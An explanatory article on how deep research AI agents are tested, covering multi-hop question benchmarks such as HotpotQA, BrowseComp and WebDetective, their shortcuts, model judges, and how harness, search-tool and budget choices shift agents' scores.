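# How deep research agents are evaluated: multi-hop question sets and model judges

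## What is a deep research agent, and how is one tested?

A deep research agent is an AI system that answers a request by planning, searching for sources, and reading and combining many of them over many steps. Someone might ask one to identify a material from a list of its measured properties, or to analyse the market for industrial robots in Saudi Arabia. The agent typically works for several minutes and returns an answer or a cited report. It is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write more text. Search tools give the model access to documents it has not memorised. Google launched such a product in late 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025 (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Deep Research*). Perplexity and xAI soon released their own.

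There are two main kinds of test for these agents. A short-answer benchmark is a set of questions, each with a brief reference answer or a list of them. A report benchmark is a set of open-ended research tasks. The agent writes a long report with citations for each task, and another language model, called a model judge, usually grades it.

### The agent's loop

The model reasons about what information is still missing, searches, opens a page, reads it, and repeats these steps until it can answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of this loop that later work still follows, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and then writes the next thought. A thought is text that the model writes for its own use. It changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the running record that the model reads before each new step.

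One of their examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The agent has a Wikipedia tool that can fetch the first five sentences of a page or find a phrase on it. It plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation. A search for the orogeny returns one sentence, which doesn't mention an eastern sector. The agent looks for that phrase further down the page and learns that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions with that name, so the agent searches again for the American one, reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and answers with that range.

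Yao and colleagues wrote this run by hand for the model to imitate, and real runs are messier. They read 50 failed runs on questions of this type and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful.

Newer agents have better tools and much longer runs, but they follow the same basic loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the toolkit to a web search that returns titles, addresses and snippets, a fetch tool that returns the content of one page, and a stop action. The agent therefore has to decide whether to open each page it finds, and one error the paper catalogues is relying on snippets without ever opening the source. A single training run of an agent often takes hundreds of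 searches, according to *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues). On *DRACO* (2026), a report benchmark from Perplexity, the company's own agent took in an average of about 779,000 tokens (word fragments) per task and wrote about 8,800. Some systems also split the work among several agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes one in which planning agents first explore sources and settle on a research plan, research agents then draft separate sections in parallel, and a review of the whole report guides local revisions.

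### What makes a request deep research

The Colorado question takes a chain of lookups, but few people would call it research. Java and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, proposed a definition that draws the line. They imagine an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer and who has a given collection of documents to search. A request counts as deep research if it meets two conditions:

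- The expert must process a large number of information units, which are pieces of text about the size of a paragraph. A typical threshold is 20 units, reached through at least 10 search queries.
- At least one of the subtasks (finding the units, processing them or combining them) needs non-trivial reasoning. As a rough test, the problem should take the expert more than ten minutes.

The team concedes that reasoning effort is hard to quantify, so the numbers are rules of thumb and the examples are more helpful. A request for all Oscar-winning films that were adapted from books by women and run 80 to 95 minutes meets both conditions. A request for the properties of the material used in one particular paper does not qualify, because there is almost nothing to search for. A request for the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, fails the second condition because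 the list is long but compiling it takes no thought. The Colorado question fails the first because it takes only three searches.

Whether a request counts as deep research depends on the documents available. If someone publishes a web page listing exactly those Oscar winners, the request no longer qualifies. Similarly, some questions need fewer steps than they appear to. The Wikipedia page for the book that won the 40th Booker Prize may also name the film based on it, so finding the film may not take a second lookup. A test that runs on the live web can therefore become easier even if its questions stay the same.

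Java and colleagues also argue that a long report does not define deep research. They see searching and reasoning as the hard part and writing as a separate problem. Yu and colleagues instead reserve "deep research" for turning many sources into an analytical report, and call searching for a specific fact "deep search". Usage has not settled, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the term "deep-research agents" throughout *BrowseComp-Plus*, although every question in their benchmark has a short answer.

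### Terms from question answering

Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on question answering. In open-domain question answering, a system receives a question and may consult a large collection of documents, but it isn't told where the answer is. For example, it might be asked when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born and have all of Wikipedia to search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this to an open-book exam. In closed-book question answering, the model has no documents or search tools, so it must give Roosevelt's birth date from its own stored knowledge.

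A hop is one link in a chain of facts, usually a step from one document to another. The Colorado question has two, from the orogeny to the High Plains and from the High Plains to an elevation. Chains can be much longer. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts hops by the number of documents a question needs, and gives an example with eight. The example starts from Clinton Hill, a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, and moves to the elementary schools in adjacent neighbourhoods. It then narrows to the schools with small classes over several years, and ends at the one with the fewest violent incidents. Each hop supplies the terms for the next search, so a mistake about the neighbourhoods carries through to every later step.

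An agent can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often give it several attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a question has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would therefore have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of about 94%. An agent that always solves the same half of the questions and never the other half would have the same pass@1, but its pass@4 would still be 50%.

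Pass@k overstates an agent's usefulness when the user sees several answers and cannot tell which one is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contrasts it with a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% for the model MiniMax M2.5 on one set of web-browsing questions, meaning that without search tools the model answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four tries.

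### The parts of an evaluation

Every test of a deep research agent has the same parts. The agent is given a task and a search environment, which is either the live web or a fixed corpus, a set of documents that stands in for it. The model runs in a harness, the software that supplies its tools and prompts, manages how much text it sees at once, and sets its budget. The agent produces an output, a judge compares it with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and a formula turns the judge's verdicts into a score. Anthropic calls one attempt at a task a trial, and the full record of a trial, including the reasoning and tool calls, a transcript, though most scores are based only on the output.

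The two benchmarks below fill in each part differently.

| Part | BrowseComp-Plus | *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 830 questions with short answers | 100 research requests adapted from real use of Perplexity |
| Search environment | Fixed corpus of 100,195 documents | Live web |
| Harness | One prompt for nearly all models and one search tool, which returns the openings of five documents | Each company's own product, or a plain model with web search and code tools |
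| Output | Short answer with sources and a confidence estimate | Cited report |
| Judge | GPT-4.1, comparing the answer with the reference | Gemini 3 Pro, checking about 39 criteria per task |
| Score | Share of answers correct | Weighted share of criteria met, less penalties |

The result measures the whole agent, including its search tool, though people tend to quote it as the model's score. Chen and colleagues showed this by changing one part at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of their questions correctly with BM25, a classic search method that matches words. With a newer tool that uses a neural network to match by meaning, it answered 70.1% of the same questions correctly, using the same documents and slightly fewer searches. This difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 whenever both used the same search tool, but o3 with the newer tool (63.5%)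 beat GPT-5 with the older one.

The harness and the judge have effects of a similar size. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with plain search and code tools and 70.5% inside Perplexity's harness. Perplexity built both the benchmark and the winning harness, which is a reason for some caution about the size of that gap. The same system in Perplexity's harness scored 50.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 75.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Repeated grading by one judge moved the scores by only a few tenths of a point, so a score with a small error margin can still depend heavily on the choice of judge. The ranking of the top four systems is stable across judges, but the ranking lower down is not, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable. For example, OpenAI's o3 agent finished 5.4 points ahead of plain Claude Opus 4.5 under one judge and 9.3 points behind it under another.

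### Why there are two kinds of test

Short answers are easy to check. If the reference answer is "1,800 to 7,000 feet", the judge only has to decide whether the agent's answer means the same thing. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out that when answers can be checked, developers can also train a model by automatically rewarding each correct one.

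Questions with one findable answer test a narrow set of skills. They do not require an agent to weigh conflicting sources or decide what to leave out, and Yu and colleagues note that an agent can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) argues that agents that excel at answer-centred tests may still be ineffective at research, which requires gathering varied evidence and opposing views.

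Report tasks look much more like the work people want done, but they are also harder to grade. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of model judges, notes that these tasks have no single correct answer and no standard way to reach one. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the underlying facts keep changing. The grader has to check whether a report is right without requiring it to match a single reference report.

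Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, show how far simple questions are from deep research questions by turning one into the other. They start with a simple factual question that has a known answer. An AI agent researches it, the evidence goes into a graph of research steps, and leftover clues from the search become the basis of a harder question. The cycle repeats until the graph stops changing, after about 14 rounds on average. By then there are about 105 separate checkpoints, instead of one answer to check.

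Java and colleagues compromise between the two by grading only the list of claims an agent arrives at. They measure how many of its claims are right and how many of the right claims it found. A claim gets no credit if it is wrong or if all its supporting details are wrong, which guards against lucky or memorised answers. This keeps the grading objective but leaves the report itself ungraded.

The tests have developed alongside the systems. TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019) mostly asked for single facts. HotpotQA (2018) introduced questions that require combining two Wikipedia passages, and MuSiQue (2022) raised the average to 2.4 documents per question, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues. In 2025, BrowseComp moved the search to the open web with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Benchmarks for written reports, such as DeepResearch Bench, appeared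 the same year, a few months after the first commercial agents. In 2026, LakeQA introduced questions that each need about 13 documents from a collection of some 40 million. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a subject a report covers, using 144 research tasks with 44,102 grading criteria, about 300 per task. The best of 16 agents scored 57%.

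## How are multi-hop questions built, and do they need every hop?

The writer of a multi-hop question has to find connected facts, then word the question so that nobody can reach the last fact without first finding the others. The second step has proved much harder than the first.

### Linking Wikipedia passages

To find facts for its questions, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) took the opening paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and recorded which other articles it linked to. Each link gives a pair of paragraphs with a subject in common. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first learn that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. The question never names Yorke, who is the bridge between the two paragraphs.

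Paid online workers wrote nearly 113,000 questions and marked the sentences that support each answer. They struggled to write sensible questions about arbitrary pairs of paragraphs, so the team limited the bridges to a hand-picked set of pages. About a quarter of the questions have no bridge and compare two things of the same kind, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams.

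The test has two versions. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two paragraphs the question was built from, mixed with eight others that use similar words. In the full-wiki setting, it has to find the right paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what a research agent does.

A later set, 2WikiMultihopQA, also joins Wikipedia articles, but it takes the connections from Wikidata, a database of facts, and fills question templates with them.

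### The one-hop shortcuts

Yang and colleagues knew that some workers had written single-hop questions. They moved 18,089 questions by workers who mostly wrote single-hop ones into the training data. They estimated that 92% of the questions in their development set were multi-hop, but in 2019 two teams showed that systems could still answer many of them in one hop.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that had no way to combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, and gave the answer from whichever paragraph looked most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 F1 in the distractor setting, when the best system on the leaderboard scored 69.8. (F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100.)

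One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve.

People can use these shortcuts too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. The team then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

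- 27 needed both hops.
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 had redundant clues. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary.
- 8 asked for a single fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

The 92% and 27% figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning a question calls for, while Min and colleagues checked whether a reader could use the paragraphs provided to answer the question without that reasoning.

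Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model further by having it score each sentence separately. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for random choice. Words shared between the question and the answer sentence explain some of this. For example, one question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence that gives the city also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". On WikiHop, an older multiple-choice set, a model given only the question and the options answered 59.7% of questions correctly, about as often as some published systems that read the documents. Sometimes only one option was the right type of answer.

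Harder distractors were of limited help. When Min and colleagues chose the eight paragraphs most likely to fool their model, its score fell to 46.8, but retraining on such paragraphs brought it back to 60.1. The model scored 38.4 in the full-wiki setting. Much of that drop came from the search step, since adding the two necessary paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones raised the score from 39.1 to 53.1.

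A large collection removes one kind of shortcut, because Wikipedia has articles on many animals. It doesn't remove redundant clues, so an agent with the whole web can still find the founder of Kaiser Ventures in one step. 2WikiMultihopQA made some progress on this problem. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced the set and reports that a single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on it than on HotpotQA.

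### Composing questions under rules

MuSiQue (2022) tested for shortcuts while constructing its questions. It joined two existing single-hop questions whenever the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, "Who wrote this novel?" and "Where was that author born?" become "Where was the author of this novel born?" To check that both questions were needed, it kept a pair only if a model failed the second question when the linking name was blank and failed the first without its supporting passage. It built chains of up to four hops this way.

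Researchers still use these sets, and MuSiQue remains the hardest of them for small agents. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* that one search agent scored 46.9 F1 on HotpotQA, 36.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 20.8 on MuSiQue. We would expect a lower score on MuSiQue if the rules work, but longer chains would also lower it.

Four other sets often appear beside these:

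- Bamboogle is a small collection of handwritten two-hop questions that a popular search engine answered wrongly.
- FRAMES has questions that each draw on several Wikipedia articles, often with some arithmetic or comparison of dates.
- GAIA sets practical tasks for a general assistant, which may involve attached files as well as the web.
- Humanity's Last Exam consists of exam questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. It tests expert knowledge and reasoning more than search, though developers often let agents search while they answer.

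### Hiding an answer behind constraints

In BrowseComp, the question writer works backwards from an obscure answer, describing it through several properties, none of which gives the agent a name to look up. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Renhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as filtering, meaning that the agent has to find the one thing that fits every clue.

An invented example shows how this differs from a chain. Suppose a country has 4,000 colleges, and a three-link question might ask which one was attended by the teacher of Harrow Point lighthouse's designer. The agent looks up the lighthouse to find its designer, Ada Renn, then looks up Renn to find her teacher, Tom Vale, then looks up Vale to find that he attended Corrie College. Each of the three lookups starts with a name the agent can type in.

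The constraint version, which has the same answer, is "Which college opened in the 1890s, stands on an island, lost its library in a fire, and taught someone whose pupil designed a lighthouse?"

| Clues applied so far | Colleges left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Opened in the 1890s | 400 |
| Stands on an island | 20 |
| Lost its library in a fire | 4 |
| Taught someone whose pupil designed a lighthouse | 1 |

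If someone suggests Corrie College, a handful of lookups will confirm it. Finding it by applying the clues in order could take 4,424 checks: 4,000 opening dates, 400 locations, 20 histories and 4 lists of former students. Starting from the rarest clue is faster. If the country has had only 60 lighthouse designers, the agent can look up each one's teacher and then each teacher's college in about 120 lookups. The puzzle therefore tests whether the agent picks a good starting clue as well as whether it keeps searching.

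Constraint questions may have more than one correct answer, a problem that chains mostly avoid. The writer can quickly confirm that Corrie College fits, but would have to check the other colleges to be certain that none of them fits too. If a second one does, an agent that finds it gets no credit for a correct answer.

### Generating questions from graphs

Good constraint questions take skilled people a long time to write, so several teams have automated the work. *DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. A language model extracted the people, places and dates in them and expanded these into a graph of related facts. Paths through the graph became 9,000 new questions at three levels of difficulty. The process cost $200 in search fees and used about 8,000 hours of GPU time.

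A level 1 question needs one or two searches and replaces a name with a simple description, such as "the capital of China" for Beijing. A level 2 question links three entities and disguises one or two of them. A level 3 question links five or six entities in a chain and replaces every name, date and place with a vague description. No single page may cover more than two consecutive entities in that chain.

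Wu and colleagues measured difficulty by running an existing agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on all the questions:

| Level | Average tool calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 10.7 | 71.3% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 23.7% |

The agent made more than twice as many calls at level 2 as at level 1, but its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell sharply only at level 3, where the chains are longer and the wording fully disguises what the question refers to. Because both change together, we can't separate the effect of extra hops from that of vague wording.

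Automation also lets mistakes through. The paper's sample question asks for a library that holds parts of an ancient biblical manuscript from a monastery at Mount Sinai, in a city "once divided during the Cold War". The reference answer is Leipzig University Library. But Leipzig was never divided (Berlin was), so a careful agent would have grounds to reject the expected answer. The agent in the sample run accepted Leipzig as close enough. Wu and colleagues also offer the 3,974 questions that their agent got wrong as an especially hard subset, which is likely to contain a higher share of faulty questions.

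### Taking the hints out of the question

Song and colleagues object to both chains and constraint puzzles because the wording reveals part of how to find the answer. Their running example is a family of Australian footballers. The question "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists the lookups in order, which they call path-hinting. Constraint questions have what they call specification-hinting. For example, a description of a radio presenter, his football career, his much younger wife and her run for parliament fits only Graham Cornes, so the agent just has to match the clues.

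One question in the WebDetective benchmark is simply "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" On the ordinary web this takes one lookup, so the benchmark gives the agent a copy of Wikipedia without the direct link between Kane and his father, Graham Cornes. The shortest remaining path of links runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. The names along the path are also masked, so that the agent can discover each person only by visiting the page before.

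Most paths through Wikipedia have nothing to do with the question, so the team tested each path with a large language model, Qwen3-235B. The model had to fail the question from memory, answer it when given all the linking sentences, and fail again whenever any one sentence was missing. This last condition tests whether a question needs every hop, at least for that model. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200, most of them with two or three hops.

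Because the team knows the path, they can score the parts of the task separately. They first check whether the agent had enough knowledge to answer. Each link counts as known if the agent visited the relevant page, or if the underlying model can fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent that took a different route also counts as having enough knowledge if a model judge can answer the question from the pages it visited. A separate search score gives extra credit to agents that combined search and memory to answer correctly in no more hops than the reference path.

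Two more scores measure how the agent used its knowledge. Each combines a precision P and a recall R using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

- For knowledge use, R is the share of questions with sufficient knowledge that the agent answered correctly. P is the share of its attempted answers that were both correct and backed by sufficient knowledge.
- For refusal, R is the share of questions with insufficient knowledge that the agent declined to answer. P is the share of its refusals that were justified in this way.

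The overall generation score is the average of the two, multiplied by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. Without this multiplication, an agent could score well by barely searching and refusing nearly everything.

Song and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025, with up to 40 tool calls per question:

| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Knowledge use (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Correct answers |
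|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 48.5% | 28.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% | 21.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% | 13.5% |

With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. The differences between columns are much larger. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking had sufficient knowledge about equally often, but GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. GPT-5 lacked sufficient knowledge for 42 questions, and its refusal score implies that it declined to answer only two of them.

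Song and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence rather than finding it, but their measure somewhat overstates this. A model may name Kane's brother when asked directly, yet never bring him up while searching for the father. WebDetective counts that fact as available, so it classifies some failures to find the path as poor use of knowledge.

The team also looked at why agents failed even when they had sufficient knowledge, by asking the question again with only the relevant pages the agent had visited. If the model still failed, they called it forgetting. If it now succeeded, they concluded that clutter from the search had led it astray. Forgetting was about ten percentage points more common on average, but for each of the five models with the most correct answers, it was no more common than being led astray. For GPT-5, the rates were 17.7% for forgetting and 32.9%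 for being led astray.

### What happens in long chains

Even a reliable agent will often fail if a question has enough steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will complete every step of a three-step question 86% of the time, but of a twelve-step question only 54% of the time.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) tests chains of about this length. Its 102 questions require 12.1 intermediate conclusions on average. Some of these lie on parallel branches, and the longest chain of dependent conclusions averages 10.4. Annotators planned each question as a graph of linked facts. A language model proposed 25 to 28 possible steps, and the annotators cut every step that the answer didn't need. Each question also depends on an image or other non-text evidence. One begins with a photograph of an iPhone, moves from its titanium frame to the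 SR-71 spy plane and on to the Smithsonian Institution, and ends with a word on an interviewee's shirt in a government video.

Guo and colleagues tested 25 systems in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, with 43.1% of final answers correct. Strict accuracy, which also requires the response to state every intermediate conclusion correctly, was 34.3%. It fell as the chains grew longer:

| Necessary conclusions | Questions | GPT-5.5 strict accuracy | o3 Deep Research strict accuracy |
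|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 48.6% | 34.3% |
| 11–12 | 34 | 29.4% | 17.6% |
| 13–15 | 23 | 26.1% | 8.7% |

Only ten questions are longer than this, too few to show whether the trend continues. Across all systems, the share of conclusions that were missing or wrong rose from 48.8% in the first third of the dependency structure to 69.3% in the last third. This rise is consistent with early mistakes causing later ones, but Guo and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove they do.

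Under strict accuracy, an agent that found the right answer and reported it in one sentence would fail, even though the systems received only the question and its image, with no instruction to show their work. Part of the gap between the two kinds of accuracy may therefore reflect how much a model explains its answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no search tool, answered 34.3% of the questions correctly, more than o3 Deep Research did. It also stated 73.2% of the intermediate conclusions, almost the same share as GPT-5.5 with search. This is the most problematic result for a test of research, because an agent may not need to look up every hop even when the question logically depends on all of them.

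### Are these questions anything like research?

A common objection to constraint puzzles is that people don't ask such questions. Few people will ever need to know what is written on that interviewee's shirt, for example. People usually name the thing they are interested in, and if they can't, they can at least answer a follow-up question. They also rarely supply a set of clues that fits exactly one answer. OpenAI's researchers conceded much of this when they introduced BrowseComp, but defended it as a test of persistence and creativity in finding information, which a useful agent needs whatever its users ask.

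The defence is reasonable, because lack of persistence is a real fault. Song and colleagues describe agents that gave up after a few failed searches and insisted that the answer was unavailable, even when told to continue. One had already found the name of Kane's brother but would not open the brother's page. A puzzle with a hidden but checkable answer exposes this fault clearly. Some real requests are also like this, such as identifying a half-remembered film, or a material from its measured properties.

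Natural-looking questions that need many hops are also hard to build. If people often want to know a fact, some page probably states it, so the question takes only one lookup. BrowseComp, DeepResearch-9K and Mr.LHDR avoid this by disguising the question. WebDetective keeps the question natural but hides the page that states the answer, so the agent searches an artificial version of the web.

Still, these puzzles do not isolate persistence well. An agent can also fail because it started from the wrong clue or because a clue was false, and it can succeed from memory. The puzzles also test only one kind of persistence, since the agent can stop when a candidate fits every clue. An agent asked to analyse the market for industrial robots in Saudi Arabia has no such signal and must decide when it has read enough.

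## What do agents score, and how much depends on the test setup?

In 2025 the best agents answered between half and just over three-quarters of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly. By mid-2026 several systems answered more than 90%:

| Date | System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
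| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | 92.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

The two earliest scores come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results. The latest comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and the others from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. In most cases, developers measured their own systems. In October 2026 the four-agent version of GPT-5.6 Sol still led the leaderboard.

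Models with downloadable weights have caught up. The best of them on Wizwand's list in late 2025 scored 47.1%, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 91.2% in July 2026. AREX-2, which is about a hundredth of Kimi K3's size, scored 84.0% in September, well above any system from 2025. Some of the rise may come from models remembering answers, which *LiveBrowseComp* examines.

BrowseComp no longer separates the leading models well. In OpenAI's comparison table, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. A small lead on BrowseComp also does little to predict results on other tests. GPT-6 Astra was 4.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on BrowseComp but 6.6 points behind it on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Developers may be relying less on BrowseComp. OpenAI's table has no BrowseComp score for Claude Fable 5.1, and the agentic search section of Anthropic's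 September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO.

### One model, several scores

Each developer chooses how long its agent may search, what happens when the agent's record gets too long, and how many agents work on a question. Each of these choices can change the score by more than the gaps between the top agents on the leaderboard.

The budget has the most obvious effect. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 up to 10 million tokens per question. OpenAI reports the best score a model achieved at any effort setting, which also favours the model slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of effort on BrowseComp-Plus, using an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, that has three settings:

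| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 13.4% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 29.9% |
| High | 23.9 | 34.6% |

The first dozen extra searches came with a gain of 16.5 points, and the next ten with a gain of under five.

Long searches create a second problem because the agent keeps a record of everything it reads, which eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% with a strategy called discard-all, which clears the accumulated history, and 69.0% with simple context folding, which trims it. That 9.6-point difference is larger than the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the leaderboard's first place. Kimi K3's score varied much less, from 91.2% when the harness condensed its record at 300,000 tokens to 90.4% with a million tokens and without condensing.

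Using several agents raised the score of every model for which the leaderboard gives both figures:

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% |

Several agents can read more in total than one, so part of the gain may come from the extra reading. The leaderboard also uses different setups to rank different companies' models. It ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first using its four-agent score, but Claude Mythos 5 ninth using its single-agent score. If it ranked both by their best result, Mythos 5 would come first.

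### How BrowseComp-Plus fixes the documents

Developers also choose the search service, and its effect is hard to measure on the live web. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that search companies change their services and don't reveal how they find pages, so an agent's score can change even when the agent hasn't. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents to search.

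BrowseComp came with questions and answers but no supporting pages. To find them, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search the web for a page supporting each clue. The model failed on 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because they could not download every page the model cited, which left 1,005 questions.

Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the passage that supported each clue and confirmed that the clues together were enough to answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also marked the gold documents, which contain the answer itself, even if only by implication. For example, if the question asks how many papers an author has published, the author's web page listing seven papers is a gold document even if the number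 seven never appears. 830 questions passed, and they averaged 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 were gold.

The corpus also needed hard negatives, which are pages that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. The hard negatives are therefore pages that a real search might return.

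This procedure removed about a third of the original questions. Many were probably faulty, but others may have been the ones whose evidence is hardest to find, even for someone who knows the answer. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp are therefore not directly comparable.

Fixing the documents let Chen and colleagues change the search tool on its own. Switching from BM25 to a neural tool, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, raised GPT-5's score from 55.9% to 70.1% and helped weaker search agents even more. Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1%, and GPT-4.1 from 14.6% to 35.4%. When the team entered each full question as a single query, the top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 14.5% with the neural tool, so an agent still has to break the question up, even with the better tool.

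### Is the hard part finding evidence or using it?

Chen and colleagues also skipped the search and gave models all the evidence documents for each question, a test known as oracle retrieval. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, up from 10.4% with the neural search tool. Annotators reviewed GPT-4.1's remaining errors and confirmed that the documents supported the right answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues got a similar result on four sets of questions with a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It failed 34 questions when it had to search, and answered 32 of them correctly when given the supporting documents.

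These results suggest that agents have more trouble finding evidence than using it, whereas Song and colleagues concluded the opposite from WebDetective. The conclusions differ partly because of what counts as finding evidence. In an oracle test, the model doesn't have to search or pick out a useful page from dozens of useless ones.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on BrowseComp-Plus with two different sets of tools. One version used a neural search tool. The other had no search engine, only command-line tools for finding exact phrases in files and reading the lines around them. The command-line version scored 80.0%, against 69.0% for the neural search version, and cost 29% less. It correctly answered 176 questions that the other version missed. For 142 of those, the neural search tool had returned at least one gold document,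 which contains the answer, and for 59 it had returned all of them.

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, take the idea further. Their harness finds relevant passages but shows the agent only the best snippet from each, and the agent can ask for the surrounding text. It also avoids showing the same snippet twice. They compared it with two existing harnesses, using the same document index throughout:

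| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch harness | OpenResearcher harness | CORE harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

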